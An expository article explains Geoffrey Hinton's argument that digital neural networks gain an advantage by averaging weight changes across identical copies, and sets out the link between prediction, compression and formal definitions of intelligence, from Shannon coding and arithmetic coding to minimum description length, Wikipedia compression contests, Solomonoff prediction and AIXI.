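# Intelligence as compression and the advantage of sharing weights across copies of a digital mind

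## Hinton's argument and the ideas it rests on

An artificial neural network that runs on digital computers can exist as thousands of identical copies at once. If one copy trains on case law, another on organic chemistry and another on Portuguese novels, the copies can then pool the changes that training made in each of them. Every copy then has the benefit of all the material, though each trained on only a small part of it. People can't pool their learning this way, so a lawyer who wants to know chemistry has to study it.

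Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, thinks this difference gives digital minds a huge advantage over biological ones and may let them overtake us. His argument also rests on the idea that intelligence is largely the ability to find short descriptions of data, as when a formula for the motion of the planets replaces a long table of their positions. Both ideas apply to neural networks, because a network has to fit what it learns into a limited number of adjustable numbers, which can then be shared with other copies of it.

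### Networks, weights and learning

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, then adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. The weights hold everything the network has learned. Hinton usually calls them connection strengths, by analogy with the connections between brain cells, and other writers call them parameters.

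Hinton's usual example is a network that recognises birds, which he explained in a StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). A unit in the lowest layer takes input from two columns of three pixels each. With large positive weights on the left column and large negative weights on the right, the inputs cancel when the columns are equally bright, and the unit becomes active only at an edge that is brighter on the left. Units in the next layer respond to combinations of edges that might form a beak or an eye, and units above those respond to a beak and an eye in the right positions for a head. Nobody could set a billion weights by hand, so the network starts with random weights and training adjusts them.

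The crudest way to adjust a neural network's weights would be to change one slightly, run a few hundred images through the network to see whether its answers improve, keep or reverse the change, and move on to the next weight. Hinton told Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that this would eventually work, but would take billions of years. Backpropagation, a procedure Hinton helped introduce in the 1980s, instead uses calculus to work out which way to change all the weights at once. The result is the gradient, a list of small changes, one per weight, that would reduce the model's error on the current data. Much of Hinton's argument depends on the fact that one machine can send this list to another.

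A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first learns to predict a large body of text piece by piece, a stage called pretraining. Its loss is its average surprise at the piece that actually comes next, usually measured in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options and three bits are enough to choose among eight, so a word to which the model gave a one-in-eight chance carries three bits of surprise. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Hinton pointed out on StarTalk that each attempt yields much less information this way, because the system learns only whether its guess was right. But the system can generate its own training data, as Go programs did by playing against themselves.

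One more term needs fixing. A copy is one running instance of a model, and copies are identical when they hold the same weights.

### The argument step by step

Hinton has lectured on the subject since 2023. He summarizes his argument in two paragraphs in the abstract of one lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacture, but in return they can run exactly the same model on physically different machines.
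2. Identical copies can therefore each learn from a different dataset and share the results efficiently by averaging their weight changes.
3. Knowledge that depends on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, as a brain's does, dies with that hardware (Hinton calls such computation mortal). It can reach another brain only if the second learns to mimic the outputs of the first, which is slow.
4. Digital machines can learn by backpropagation, which scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

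Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than humans.

In the averaging step of premise 2, *N* copies start from the same weights *w*, and copy *i* computes a change Δ*ᵢ*. After the exchange, every copy holds *w* + (Δ₁ + … + Δ*ɴ*)/*N*. The copies are identical again and can repeat the cycle for as long as there is material. Starting from identical weights matters because each weight then plays the same part in every copy, so a change that one copy computed makes sense in all the others. The connections in two people's brains don't correspond in this way.

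Premises 2 and 4 support the conclusion independently. A single digital model might still learn better than a brain, thanks to backpropagation, even if copies could not share anything. If brains turned out to have a learning procedure as good as backpropagation, they would still be unable to merge. Hinton does not claim to know which learning procedure the brain uses. In a podcast interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called it a big open question and the one he would work on if he were still doing research.

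The argument also has a gap between its premises, which are about acquiring knowledge, and its conclusion, which is about intelligence. An encyclopedia holds more knowledge than any reader, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. In his interviews, though not in the abstract, Hinton uses compression to connect knowledge with the ability to think.

### A change of mind in 2023

For most of his career, Hinton believed that making digital systems work more like brains would make them smarter, as he said in June 2026 in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*. During his last couple of years at Google, he looked for ways to run large language models on low-power analog hardware, in which learning would exploit the quirks of each device. He told Sana that he never made it work, but that he came to appreciate digital computation by trying. He recalled on StarTalk that by the beginning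 of 2023 he had become "really nervous" about the idea that digital intelligence might simply be better than analog intelligence.

Hinton gives two reasons for his alarm. One was that chatbots built at Google, before OpenAI's became famous, could explain why a joke was funny. In the extract CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI safety*, he says this had long been his private test of understanding. The other was the realisation that copies can share what they learn. Sorensen (2023), in *Geoffrey Hinton talks "responsible AI" at a packed Convocation Hall event*, reported that he was already giving both reasons in Toronto in October 2023, when he cited rapid progress in language models and the ability of digital systems to copy themselves and share information. Hinton had left Google at the end of April that year. He told interviewers for a University of Edinburgh history project that he left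 because he was old and that he used the opportunity to warn about the dangers of AI. In December 2024, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he regretted not having worried sooner and said he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off.

Hinton's argument has changed little since then, but its numbers have become more specific. The abstract for his June 2025 lecture, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, lists two "huge advantages" of digital minds. They can survive the destruction of their hardware as long as someone has stored the weights, and they can merge what they learn, which makes them "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". Hinton gives this efficiency as one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

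A year later, in a podcast interview written up in Kantrowitz (2026), *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, Hinton described how the copies share what they learn and estimated how much information they exchange. Each copy calculates a change to its weights, and then all of them change by the average. He called this "very democratic," as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. He estimated that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits, or about one bit per weight, whereas a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits.

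Hinton's tone has grown more urgent. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that people are "creating alien beings" and have only a couple of years to adapt. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, also reports a complaint from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. Huang also called it unscientific to estimate, as Hinton does, a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. Their dispute is about forecasts, and the premises about copies and weights do not depend on who is right.

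### Where compression enters

In October 2023 Hinton compared chatbots with brains in an American television interview, which CBS News transcribed in *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). He said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion. Yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do", which suggested to him that it has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

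The comparison alone proves less than that. The chatbot was trained on far more text than any person could read, and that alone might explain why it knows more. A brain also needs its connections for walking, seeing and catching a ball, not only for facts. Nobody has shown that one biological connection is equivalent to one weight.

Hinton's later account is more careful. On StarTalk he said that brains and language models are solving slightly different problems. A life lasts two or three billion seconds, so a brain with 100 trillion connections has more than 30,000 for every second of experience. A large language model has one per cent as many connections and, he said, thousands of times more experience, which leaves it with less than one connection for the equivalent of each second. The brain has to learn as much as possible from each experience, while the model has to fit an enormous amount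 of experience into very few connections, and Hinton thinks backpropagation is extremely good at that. This supports a narrower claim about how much experience a model can fit into its connections. It does not show that a chatbot learns more than a child does from the same hour, and Hinton's description suggests that the child learns more.

Hinton thinks this squeezing forces a model to understand. A model with so few connections cannot keep a separate record of everything in its training text, so it has to find structure that different things share, store that structure once and use it for all of them. His favourite illustration comes from asking GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. The model answered that the energies and timescales are very different, but that a hotter heap generates heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons generates neutrons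 faster. Hinton takes this as a sign that the model had grasped the idea of a chain reaction and was using it to compress both cases into its weights. He expects the same process to have found many analogies that no person has noticed, and he regards such analogies as a source of creativity.

Compression connects knowledge to intelligence in this argument. If the only way to hold so much knowledge in so little space is to discover what things have in common, then a system that holds that much must have made many such discoveries. A good answer to the compost riddle is weak evidence for this, because the comparison may have appeared in the model's training text. But the argument does not depend on that example, and it yields a testable prediction: models that compress text better should also be better at tasks that require thought.

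Compression is also relevant to what the copies send one another. Each copy sends what it learned from the case law or the chemistry textbook, rather than the text itself. It sends one number per weight, so the list is the same length whether the copy went through a page or a million pages. The list is far longer than a single page, and is shorter than the source only when the source is very large. It condenses experience in the sense that one copy has already done the learning, which saves the others that work.

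### Three claims that can fail separately

Someone can share Hinton's alarm without accepting his account of how the systems work. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who annotated the CBS transcript line by line, says he thinks Hinton is wrong about some of the science but right about what is at stake. Someone could also accept any one of the following three scientific claims and reject the other two.

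The claim that compression is intelligence, or a large part of it, depends partly on definitions and partly on evidence. An ordinary file-compression program can compress text, but nobody credits it with thought. Defenders of the claim must either explain why much better compression would be different in kind or accept that the program has a very small amount of intelligence. Digital copies could share what they learn even if the claim were false.

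Hinton's account of sharing is a claim about engineering, and the averaging formula already presents a difficulty because it divides by the number of copies. If only one copy in a thousand encounters a fact, the resulting change to its weights enters the average at a thousandth of its strength. How much of that fact every copy ends up with depends on how often the copies merge, how large their update steps are and whether their changes conflict. Copies that developers train together in a data centre can pool what they learn, but this does not mean that copies answering the public's questions do so.

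The claim that sharing gives a lasting advantage is about competition between minds, which depends on more than learning speed. Digital minds need more energy, according to Premise 1. In the Sana interview, Hinton estimated that large language models need roughly a megawatt of power and the brain about 30 watts, a ratio of more than 30,000 to one. Identical copies also have the same blind spots, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

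## Why predicting well and compressing well are the same task

Hinton's account of how models come to understand things depends on compression, but developers train language models to predict the next piece of text. The two tasks are the same because anyone can turn a predictor into a file compressor, and better predictions produce smaller files. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, laid the basis for this in 1948.

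### What a symbol costs

Suppose someone wants to send three letters from an alphabet of eight. If neither the sender nor the receiver knows which letters are more likely, each letter takes three binary digits, or bits, so the message takes 9 bits. Now suppose both have the same model, which gives each possible next letter a probability before it arrives. If the letters that came had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the message needs only 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. If the model had given each of them a probability of 1/2, the message would need only 3 bits.

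In general, a symbol to which the model gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so each doubling of the probability saves one bit. The rule uses a logarithm because the symbols' probabilities multiply, while their lengths in bits add. The 6-bit message had a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, and six binary digits have exactly 64 possible values.

Short codes are scarce. Only two codes have one digit and only four have two, so giving one message a shorter code means giving others longer ones. Probability is scarce in the same way, since probabilities must add up to 1. If the model gave a letter a probability of only 1/64 and that letter came up, its code would be 6 bits long, twice the length needed without a model.

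By Shannon's source coding theorem, if a source draws symbols independently with true probabilities *P*, no code that allows exact recovery can use fewer bits per symbol, on average, than the entropy *H*(*P*) = −Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ *P*(*x*). A code based on a model with different probabilities *Q* uses an extra Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ (*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) bits per symbol on average. Li's *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs* calls this excess redundancy. It is zero when the model is right and positive otherwise. For example, a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, so a record of a thousand tosses can be compressed to about 470 bits, while a code based on a fair coin would use 1,000.

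Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, but Shannon estimated in 1950 that the limit for compressing it is about 1 bit per character. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* cites this figure as a target for compressors.

### Arithmetic coding step by step

Each toss of the biased coin that comes up heads should cost only 0.15 bits, but a file can't hold a fraction of a binary digit. Arithmetic coding, which dates from 1976, gets round this by turning the whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. For the 6-bit message above it works like this:

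1. Take the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among the eight letters, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability. The first letter of the message has probability 1/2, so its stretch might run from 0 to 1/2. Keep that stretch and discard the rest.
2. Get new probabilities from the model, which now has the first letter to go on, and divide the kept stretch in those proportions. The second letter, with probability 1/4, gets a quarter of it, say from 1/8 to 1/4.
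3. Do the same for the third letter. With probability 1/8 it gets an eighth of what remains, say from 10/64 to 11/64.
4. Send the shortest binary fraction that picks out the final stretch. Here that is 0.001010, which equals 10/64, so the message is the six digits 001010.

The receiver decodes the message by running the same model. 10/64 lies between 0 and 1/2, which identifies the first letter. Given that letter, the model produces the same probabilities for the second letter as it did for the sender. 10/64 falls between 1/8 and 1/4, which identifies the second letter. The sender and receiver must also agree on the message's length or on a symbol that ends it.

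These stretches line up with binary fractions, but usually they don't, and the code is then slightly longer than the ideal. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the word "AIXI" in a three-letter alphabet. The final stretch runs from 0.322 to 0.341, for which the ideal length is about 5.7 bits, and the code takes 7. The overhead is always less than two bits per message, however long the message is, so it is negligible over a whole book.

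The sender and receiver must compute exactly the same probabilities, because even a small rounding difference moves the boundaries and can turn everything after that point into gibberish. For this reason, *cmix-obias*, a recent entry in a compression contest, includes a short test to check whether a processor gives the same approximate values for certain calculations as the machine that compressed the file. Compression with a neural network therefore relies on the first premise of Hinton's argument, that different machines can run exactly the same model.

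### From code length to training loss

The compressed length of a text of *T* pieces, in bits, is the sum of −log₂ *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁ … *xₜ*₋₁), where *xₜ* is the piece at position *t* and the bar means "given everything before it". Dividing by *T* gives the average surprise per piece, which is the loss that pretraining minimises. At a loss of 3 bits, a million pieces compress to 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes. Researchers also report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely pieces each time.

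When developers lower a model's loss on a text, they also shorten the compressed file the model could make from it, even if no one makes that file. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) builds on this equivalence and finds that models' average test scores closely track how well they compress text.

A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. We can append each possible next character to a text, compress the result, and give a character that adds *k* bits a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. *Can gzip be a language model?* (Barry, 2026) uses the same principle to generate text with gzip, a common file compressor that saves space mainly by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones. Barry loaded some Shakespeare into gzip's window and searched for continuations that added the fewest bytes. One line of the output was "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel".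 The output looks like a play but makes no sense, which is about what a predictor can achieve if it can exploit only repetition within the last 32 kilobytes.

### Counting the model

The receiver needs the model to decode the message, but so far we haven't counted the model's size. Without counting it, a "decompressor" with the whole of *Hamlet* stored inside it could reproduce the play from a one-bit message. A fair measure has to include everything the receiver needs. The smallest possible total is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text, which is called the text's Kolmogorov complexity.

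A two-part code sends a model's weights, then the data encoded using those weights. The total length is *L*(weights) + *L*(data | weights). In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the model that minimises this sum, a principle known as minimum description length. A model that is too simple leaves the encoded data long, while the weights of one that is too elaborate add more length than they remove from the encoded data. The principle therefore penalises a model for memorising random details of the data.

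In 1993, three decades before he raised the alarm about digital minds, Hinton worked with Drew van Camp on how many bits it takes to send the weights of a neural network. Sending each weight to full precision is wasteful, because many slightly different settings predict about equally well. Their method instead describes a range of good settings. The sender uses some other data to pick one setting from the range, and the receiver can later work out how the sender chose and recover that data. The digits that would have been unnecessary precision therefore carry useful information, and they are subtracted from the length of the message. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) explains that the net length is the divergence between the distribution of good settings and a distribution that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. The extra bits needed when a biased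 coin is assumed to be fair are the same kind of quantity. The net length still depends on the agreed distribution, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes as a "seemingly arbitrary" choice.

In a paper at the 2024 machine-learning conference ICLR, Delétang and colleagues used large models' predictions and arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Although Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, had trained mainly on text, it shrank the images to 43.4 per cent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 per cent, according to the abstract, or to 48.0 and 21.0 per cent according to the results table. Either pair of figures beats PNG (58.5 per cent) and FLAC (30.3 per cent), formats designed for images and audio. The model's weights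 stayed fixed, so it had to pick up the patterns of each piece from the earlier bytes in that piece.

Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, compressed the Wikipedia text to 8.9 per cent of its original size, against 32.3 per cent for gzip. Delétang and colleagues then counted the weights as part of the compressed size, at two bytes each, which raised Llama 2's total to 1,408.9 per cent, about fourteen times the size of the original file. Compressing the weights hardly helps, since gzip took only 8 per cent off those of a smaller network. Their best neural compressor on this measure had only 3.2 million weights and was trained on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. It reached 17.7 per cent with its weights included. But it was useless for anything else and more than doubled the size of the images, because it made confident predictions suited to Wikipedia, and each wrong one took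 many bits to correct.

Another problem with the Wikipedia figures is that a large model may have trained on the text it compresses, as Chinchilla had. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, avoided this by testing models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series on news and a papal encyclical published a year after the models' release. He also tested them on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel in an invented mixture of languages. The table gives his results in bits per byte, not counting the size of the weights. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte.

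| Text | gzip | zstd, a newer compressor | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | Qwen3, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news, 2026 | 3.03 | 2.47 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Papal encyclical, May 2026 | 2.74 | 2.38 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| *Finnegans Wake* | 3.68 | 3.25 | 2.11 | 1.87 |

The larger model compresses every text better, and it compresses the news to well below Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character. The news articles were written after both models were trained, so neither model can have memorised them, and the savings come from regularities that carry over to new text. Joyce's novel takes about three times as many bits per byte as the news, as expected, because it deliberately breaks the usual patterns of English.

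Counting the weights as part of the compressed size reverses the order here too. At one byte per weight, the smaller model takes up 600 megabytes, which brings its rate on the one-megabyte news sample to 4,801 bits per byte. But the weights are counted only once, however much text the model compresses. The model saves about 1.67 bits per byte compared with zstd, so it needs about 2.88 gigabytes of similar news to offset the 4.8 billion bits in its weights. Language models train on far more text than that, so the weights would be a modest part of the total size if the models compressed their own training data.

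### Letting the receiver learn too

The sender doesn't have to send the weights. In an online code, also called a prequential code, sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, whose random weights come from an agreed seed. The sender encodes the first stretch of text using the network's poor initial predictions. Once the receiver has decoded it, both train their networks on that stretch in exactly the same way, so they end up with the same new weights. The sender then encodes the next stretch using the improved predictions, and so on to the end of the text.

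The total number of bits sent is the sum of the network's losses on each stretch of text, measured before it trains on that stretch, plus the size of the training program. The summed losses are the area under the curve on a graph of loss against the amount of text processed. The number of weights doesn't add to the total, so a network with a trillion weights takes no more bits to send than one with a thousand if both learn equally fast.

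The curve also shows how much the network had to learn. Suppose that a billion pieces of text take an average of 4 bits each to encode over the whole run, and that the trained network would need only 3. Then 1 billion of the 4 billion bits sent were needed because the network started out untrained. These extra bits correspond to the area between the curve and the final loss, which *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses to estimate the model's description length.

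*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared this online code with one in the style of Hinton and van Camp. Both codes described the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to a receiver who already had the images. The online code took 4.10 kilobits, about 2 per cent of the uncompressed length and a sixth of the length of the other code. Its network classified 99.5 per cent of new digits correctly. Big networks had looked like bad compressors largely because the method of describing their weights was inefficient.

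The two networks in an online code are identical copies. Unlike the copies in Hinton's argument, they train on the same data in the same order, so they compute the same weight changes and don't need to exchange them. This keeps the message short but saves no computation, because the receiver's copy has to repeat all the training.

### A billion bytes of Wikipedia

One example is tufazip, a compressor that Tommy He of the research company Tufa Labs described in October 2026. It compresses enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia, to 105,388,353 bytes (He, 2026, *tufazip*). That total, about 0.84 bits per byte, includes the decoder and everything else needed to restore the file exactly.

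The predictor is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 163 million weights in 12 layers. Even at one byte each, those weights would take up 163 megabytes, more than the whole compressed file. So He combined the two ways of giving the decoder a model, storing trained weights and learning them during decoding. The package contains a small network, trained beforehand, whose 34 million weights take up 4.33 megabytes, or about one bit per weight. The decoder copies this network's two trained layers into the 12 layers of the larger one. The copies then change separately as the larger network trains on each stretch of Wikipedia it has just decoded. This repeats the training done during compression, so by the end the decoder has rebuilt all the learned weights.

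The starting network takes up about 4 per cent of the package, and it's worth including only if it saves more than 4.33 megabytes elsewhere. It can do so because an online code uses the most bits at the beginning, when an untrained network predicts badly. The starting network's prior learning improves those early predictions, which saves some of those bits.

Compressing this well takes a lot of computation. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that tufazip needs two of Nvidia's B200 chips and about a week to compress the file, and the same again to restore it. An old version of gzip compresses it in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, though its output is three times as large. Compressors that use a ready-made language model and never update its weights are much faster than tufazip, but the receiver must already have the model. *High-Throughput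 LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 181 kilobytes a second on a single older chip, which would compress a gigabyte in about an hour and a half.

He entered tufazip in a contest that the computer scientist Matt Mahoney has run for about twenty years. It ranks programs by the size of the compressed enwik9 plus the size of the decompressor. In March 2026 the leader was nncp, with 107,261,318 bytes, according to Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*. Tufazip beat that by almost 1.9 million bytes but was only second when He submitted it on 7 September. Downing reported that by 21 November a dozen hybrid compressors could beat its score. The hybrids don't rely on a neural network alone for their predictions, so tufazip holds the record only among compressors that do.

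A related contest pays for progress on the same file. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, set it up in 2006 because, according to its website, intelligence is a slippery concept but "file sizes are hard numbers". As of June 2026 the record was 110,793,128 bytes, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024 with fx2-cmix, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. They received €7,950, since the award is €500,000 multiplied by the fractional improvement on the previous record. The next winner has to get below 109,685,197 bytes, a cut of 1 per cent. Tufazip's result is well under that, but it doesn't qualify because entries must finish within 50 hours and use less than 10 gigabytes of memory. Those limits also explain why the prize record is larger than the best results in Mahoney's table.

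A smaller file proves that a program has found more regularity in enwik9, but that regularity may not be interesting. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the entries learn syntax, semantics or just formatting, and suspects that the recent ones fit this one file too closely. The prize's rules explicitly allow authors to tune their programs to it. Counting the decompressor's size stops anyone from hiding large parts of Wikipedia in the program, but it does little to prevent tuning, because a setting takes up only a few bytes. An author can try hundreds of settings and keep the one that compresses enwik9 best.

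## Defining intelligence by the shortest description

Programs that compete on enwik9 have to compress only one file, but a general definition of intelligence has to cover every possible file and, because intelligent beings also act, every possible situation. Mathematicians and computer scientists built such a definition between the 1960s and 2007. They began with a measure of how simple a piece of data is and used it to define an ideal predictor. Compression fully accounts for this predictor, but not for the actions and rewards they then added to define an ideal agent. Finally, they defined a score for any agent.

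### The shortest program

The theory measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a piece of data. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, write it as

*K*(*x*) = min { *l*(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here *x* is a string of binary digits, *p* is a program, *l*(*p*) is the program's length in bits, and *U*(*p*) is what the computer *U* outputs when it runs *p*. *U*, the reference machine, must be universal, meaning it can imitate any other computer when given the right program. The minimum is over all programs that output *x*.

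A string of a million binary digits that alternates, 010101 and so on, can be printed by a very short program. The program needs only an instruction to print "01" and a count of 500,000, which might take 100 bits. A string of the same length that records tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of this length but fewer than 2^999,980 programs that are more than 20 bits shorter, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits.

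A whole can be simpler than its parts. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Marcus Hutter*, Hutter gives the example of a library that holds every possible 500-page book. A short program can print all of them in order, but a program that prints one particular book has to specify which one, and that usually takes a great many bits.

The value of *K* depends on the reference machine, since a machine with a built-in command for alternating strings would need fewer bits to describe one. But any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, switching machines adds at most 1,000 bits to the complexity of any string. That is negligible for a gigabyte of text, but it is far more than the number of bits needed to write out a string of 50 digits.

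### Predicting with every program at once

A short program for the data so far also suggests what comes next. After a hundred ones, "keep printing 1" is shorter than "print a hundred ones, then a hundred zeros", and most people would bet on another one. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, turned this into a general method of prediction in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor keeps every program whose output begins with the data so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−*l*(*p*)), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The total weight for a string *x* is

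*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*l*(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

The probability that the next digit is 1 is then *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), where *x*1 means *x* followed by a 1.

Suppose the program that alternates forever takes 100 bits. A program that alternates for a million digits and then prints only ones must also specify when to switch, so suppose it takes 130. Its weight is smaller by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. If these were the only two programs, the predictor would be almost certain that the pattern will continue. For the coin string, programs that continue with a 0 have about as much weight as programs that continue with a 1, so the predictor gives each digit a probability of about a half.

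If a program of *K* bits generates the data, that program always belongs to the sum, so *M*(*x*) never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, however long *x* becomes. By the coding rule from the previous section, the entire endless sequence then takes at most *K* bits to encode. Each time the predictor gives the correct digit a probability of a half or less, encoding that digit takes at least one bit, so the predictor can favor the wrong digit at most *K* times. For the alternating sequence, that means no more than 100 mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this limit guarantees nothing for short data, because if the shortest program is longer than the data, the predictor may get every digit wrong.

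Most real data are noisy. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time produces sequences that no short program can reproduce, but the coin has a short description. For such cases the predictor averages over sources, which assign probabilities, rather than over fixed outputs. If the true source is *μ*, this average gives any data at least 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) times the probability that *μ* gives them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this property dominance. The predictor therefore needs at most *K*(*μ*) more bits in total to encode the data than someone who knew the source from the start. Solomonoff showed that the complexity of the source also limits the total squared error in the predicted probabilities, which *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls the main justification for the method. Because this total stays finite over endless predictions, the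 errors must shrink towards zero.

Ideal prediction is, in a precise sense, compression. An online code uses extra bits while its network learns. With Solomonoff's predictor, the number of extra bits stays below the length of the shortest description of whatever produced the data.

The guarantee covers every computable source, but it is weak unless the source is simple. Intelligence tests rely on a similar assumption. Legg and Hutter note that 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2*k*, which gives 10 next, but also fits 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, which gives 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because they follow Occam's razor and prefer the simpler rule. Hutter told Fridman that one can accept the razor because it has worked, or assume the world is simple and prove that the razor is the best policy. Neither option shows that the world is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial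 Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

### Adding actions and rewards

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what happens next. In each cycle of AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter proposed in 2000, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and, as Solomonoff did, gives the simpler ones more weight. After each cycle it raises the weight of the environments that predicted what happened and lowers the weight of the others. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan, averaged over all those environments, takes the first action of the best plan, and starts again.

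Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show why good predictions aren't enough. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward or climb for none. From the top, it slides down and gets a larger reward. All the rewards halve with each cycle. Resting for the first two cycles earns 1/32 and then 1/64, while climbing and sliding earns nothing and then 1/4. Two agents could know these rules perfectly, and so predict equally well, but if one looked only one step ahead, it would stay at the bottom.

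To score any agent, Legg and Hutter add up how well it does everywhere:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ* in *E*.

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, and *π* is its policy, the rule it uses to choose each action given everything that has happened so far. *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. A simple learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation therefore scores higher than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which plays chess very well but fails at trivial games. AIXI has the highest score of any agent by construction.

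This formula uses compression only in its weights and doesn't measure how much an agent stores. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores, without compression, a ready-made answer to everything anyone could say to it. Legg and Hutter reply that such a machine would count as intelligent if it scored highly, however absurdly inefficient it was. Their definition therefore equates intelligence with success rather than with compression. It follows mathematically that the most successful agent conceivable would combine an ideal compressor with a planner and a goal.

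Hutter made a similar distinction when Fridman asked whether all human endeavour is compression. He answered that all of science is, though perhaps not all of humanity, and he treated the design of experiments separately. Once scientists have the data, he said, he sees no difference between compressing, understanding and predicting it.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, cites results showing that AIXI's predictor could in principle perform most of the agent's functions, and describes pretraining as an approximation to universal compression that improves with scale. But the report's recipe for a general agent still adds planning and decision-making to the predictor, and it leaves open how far today's models learn to plan through reinforcement learning. Even a predictor that did all the planning would need a reward to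 determine which predicted future to aim for.

### Objections from within the theory

No program can calculate *K* for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. One can run all programs side by side and record the shortest that has produced the data so far, but a shorter one may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish. AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score have the same problem, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's introduction to the theory, calls its major drawback.

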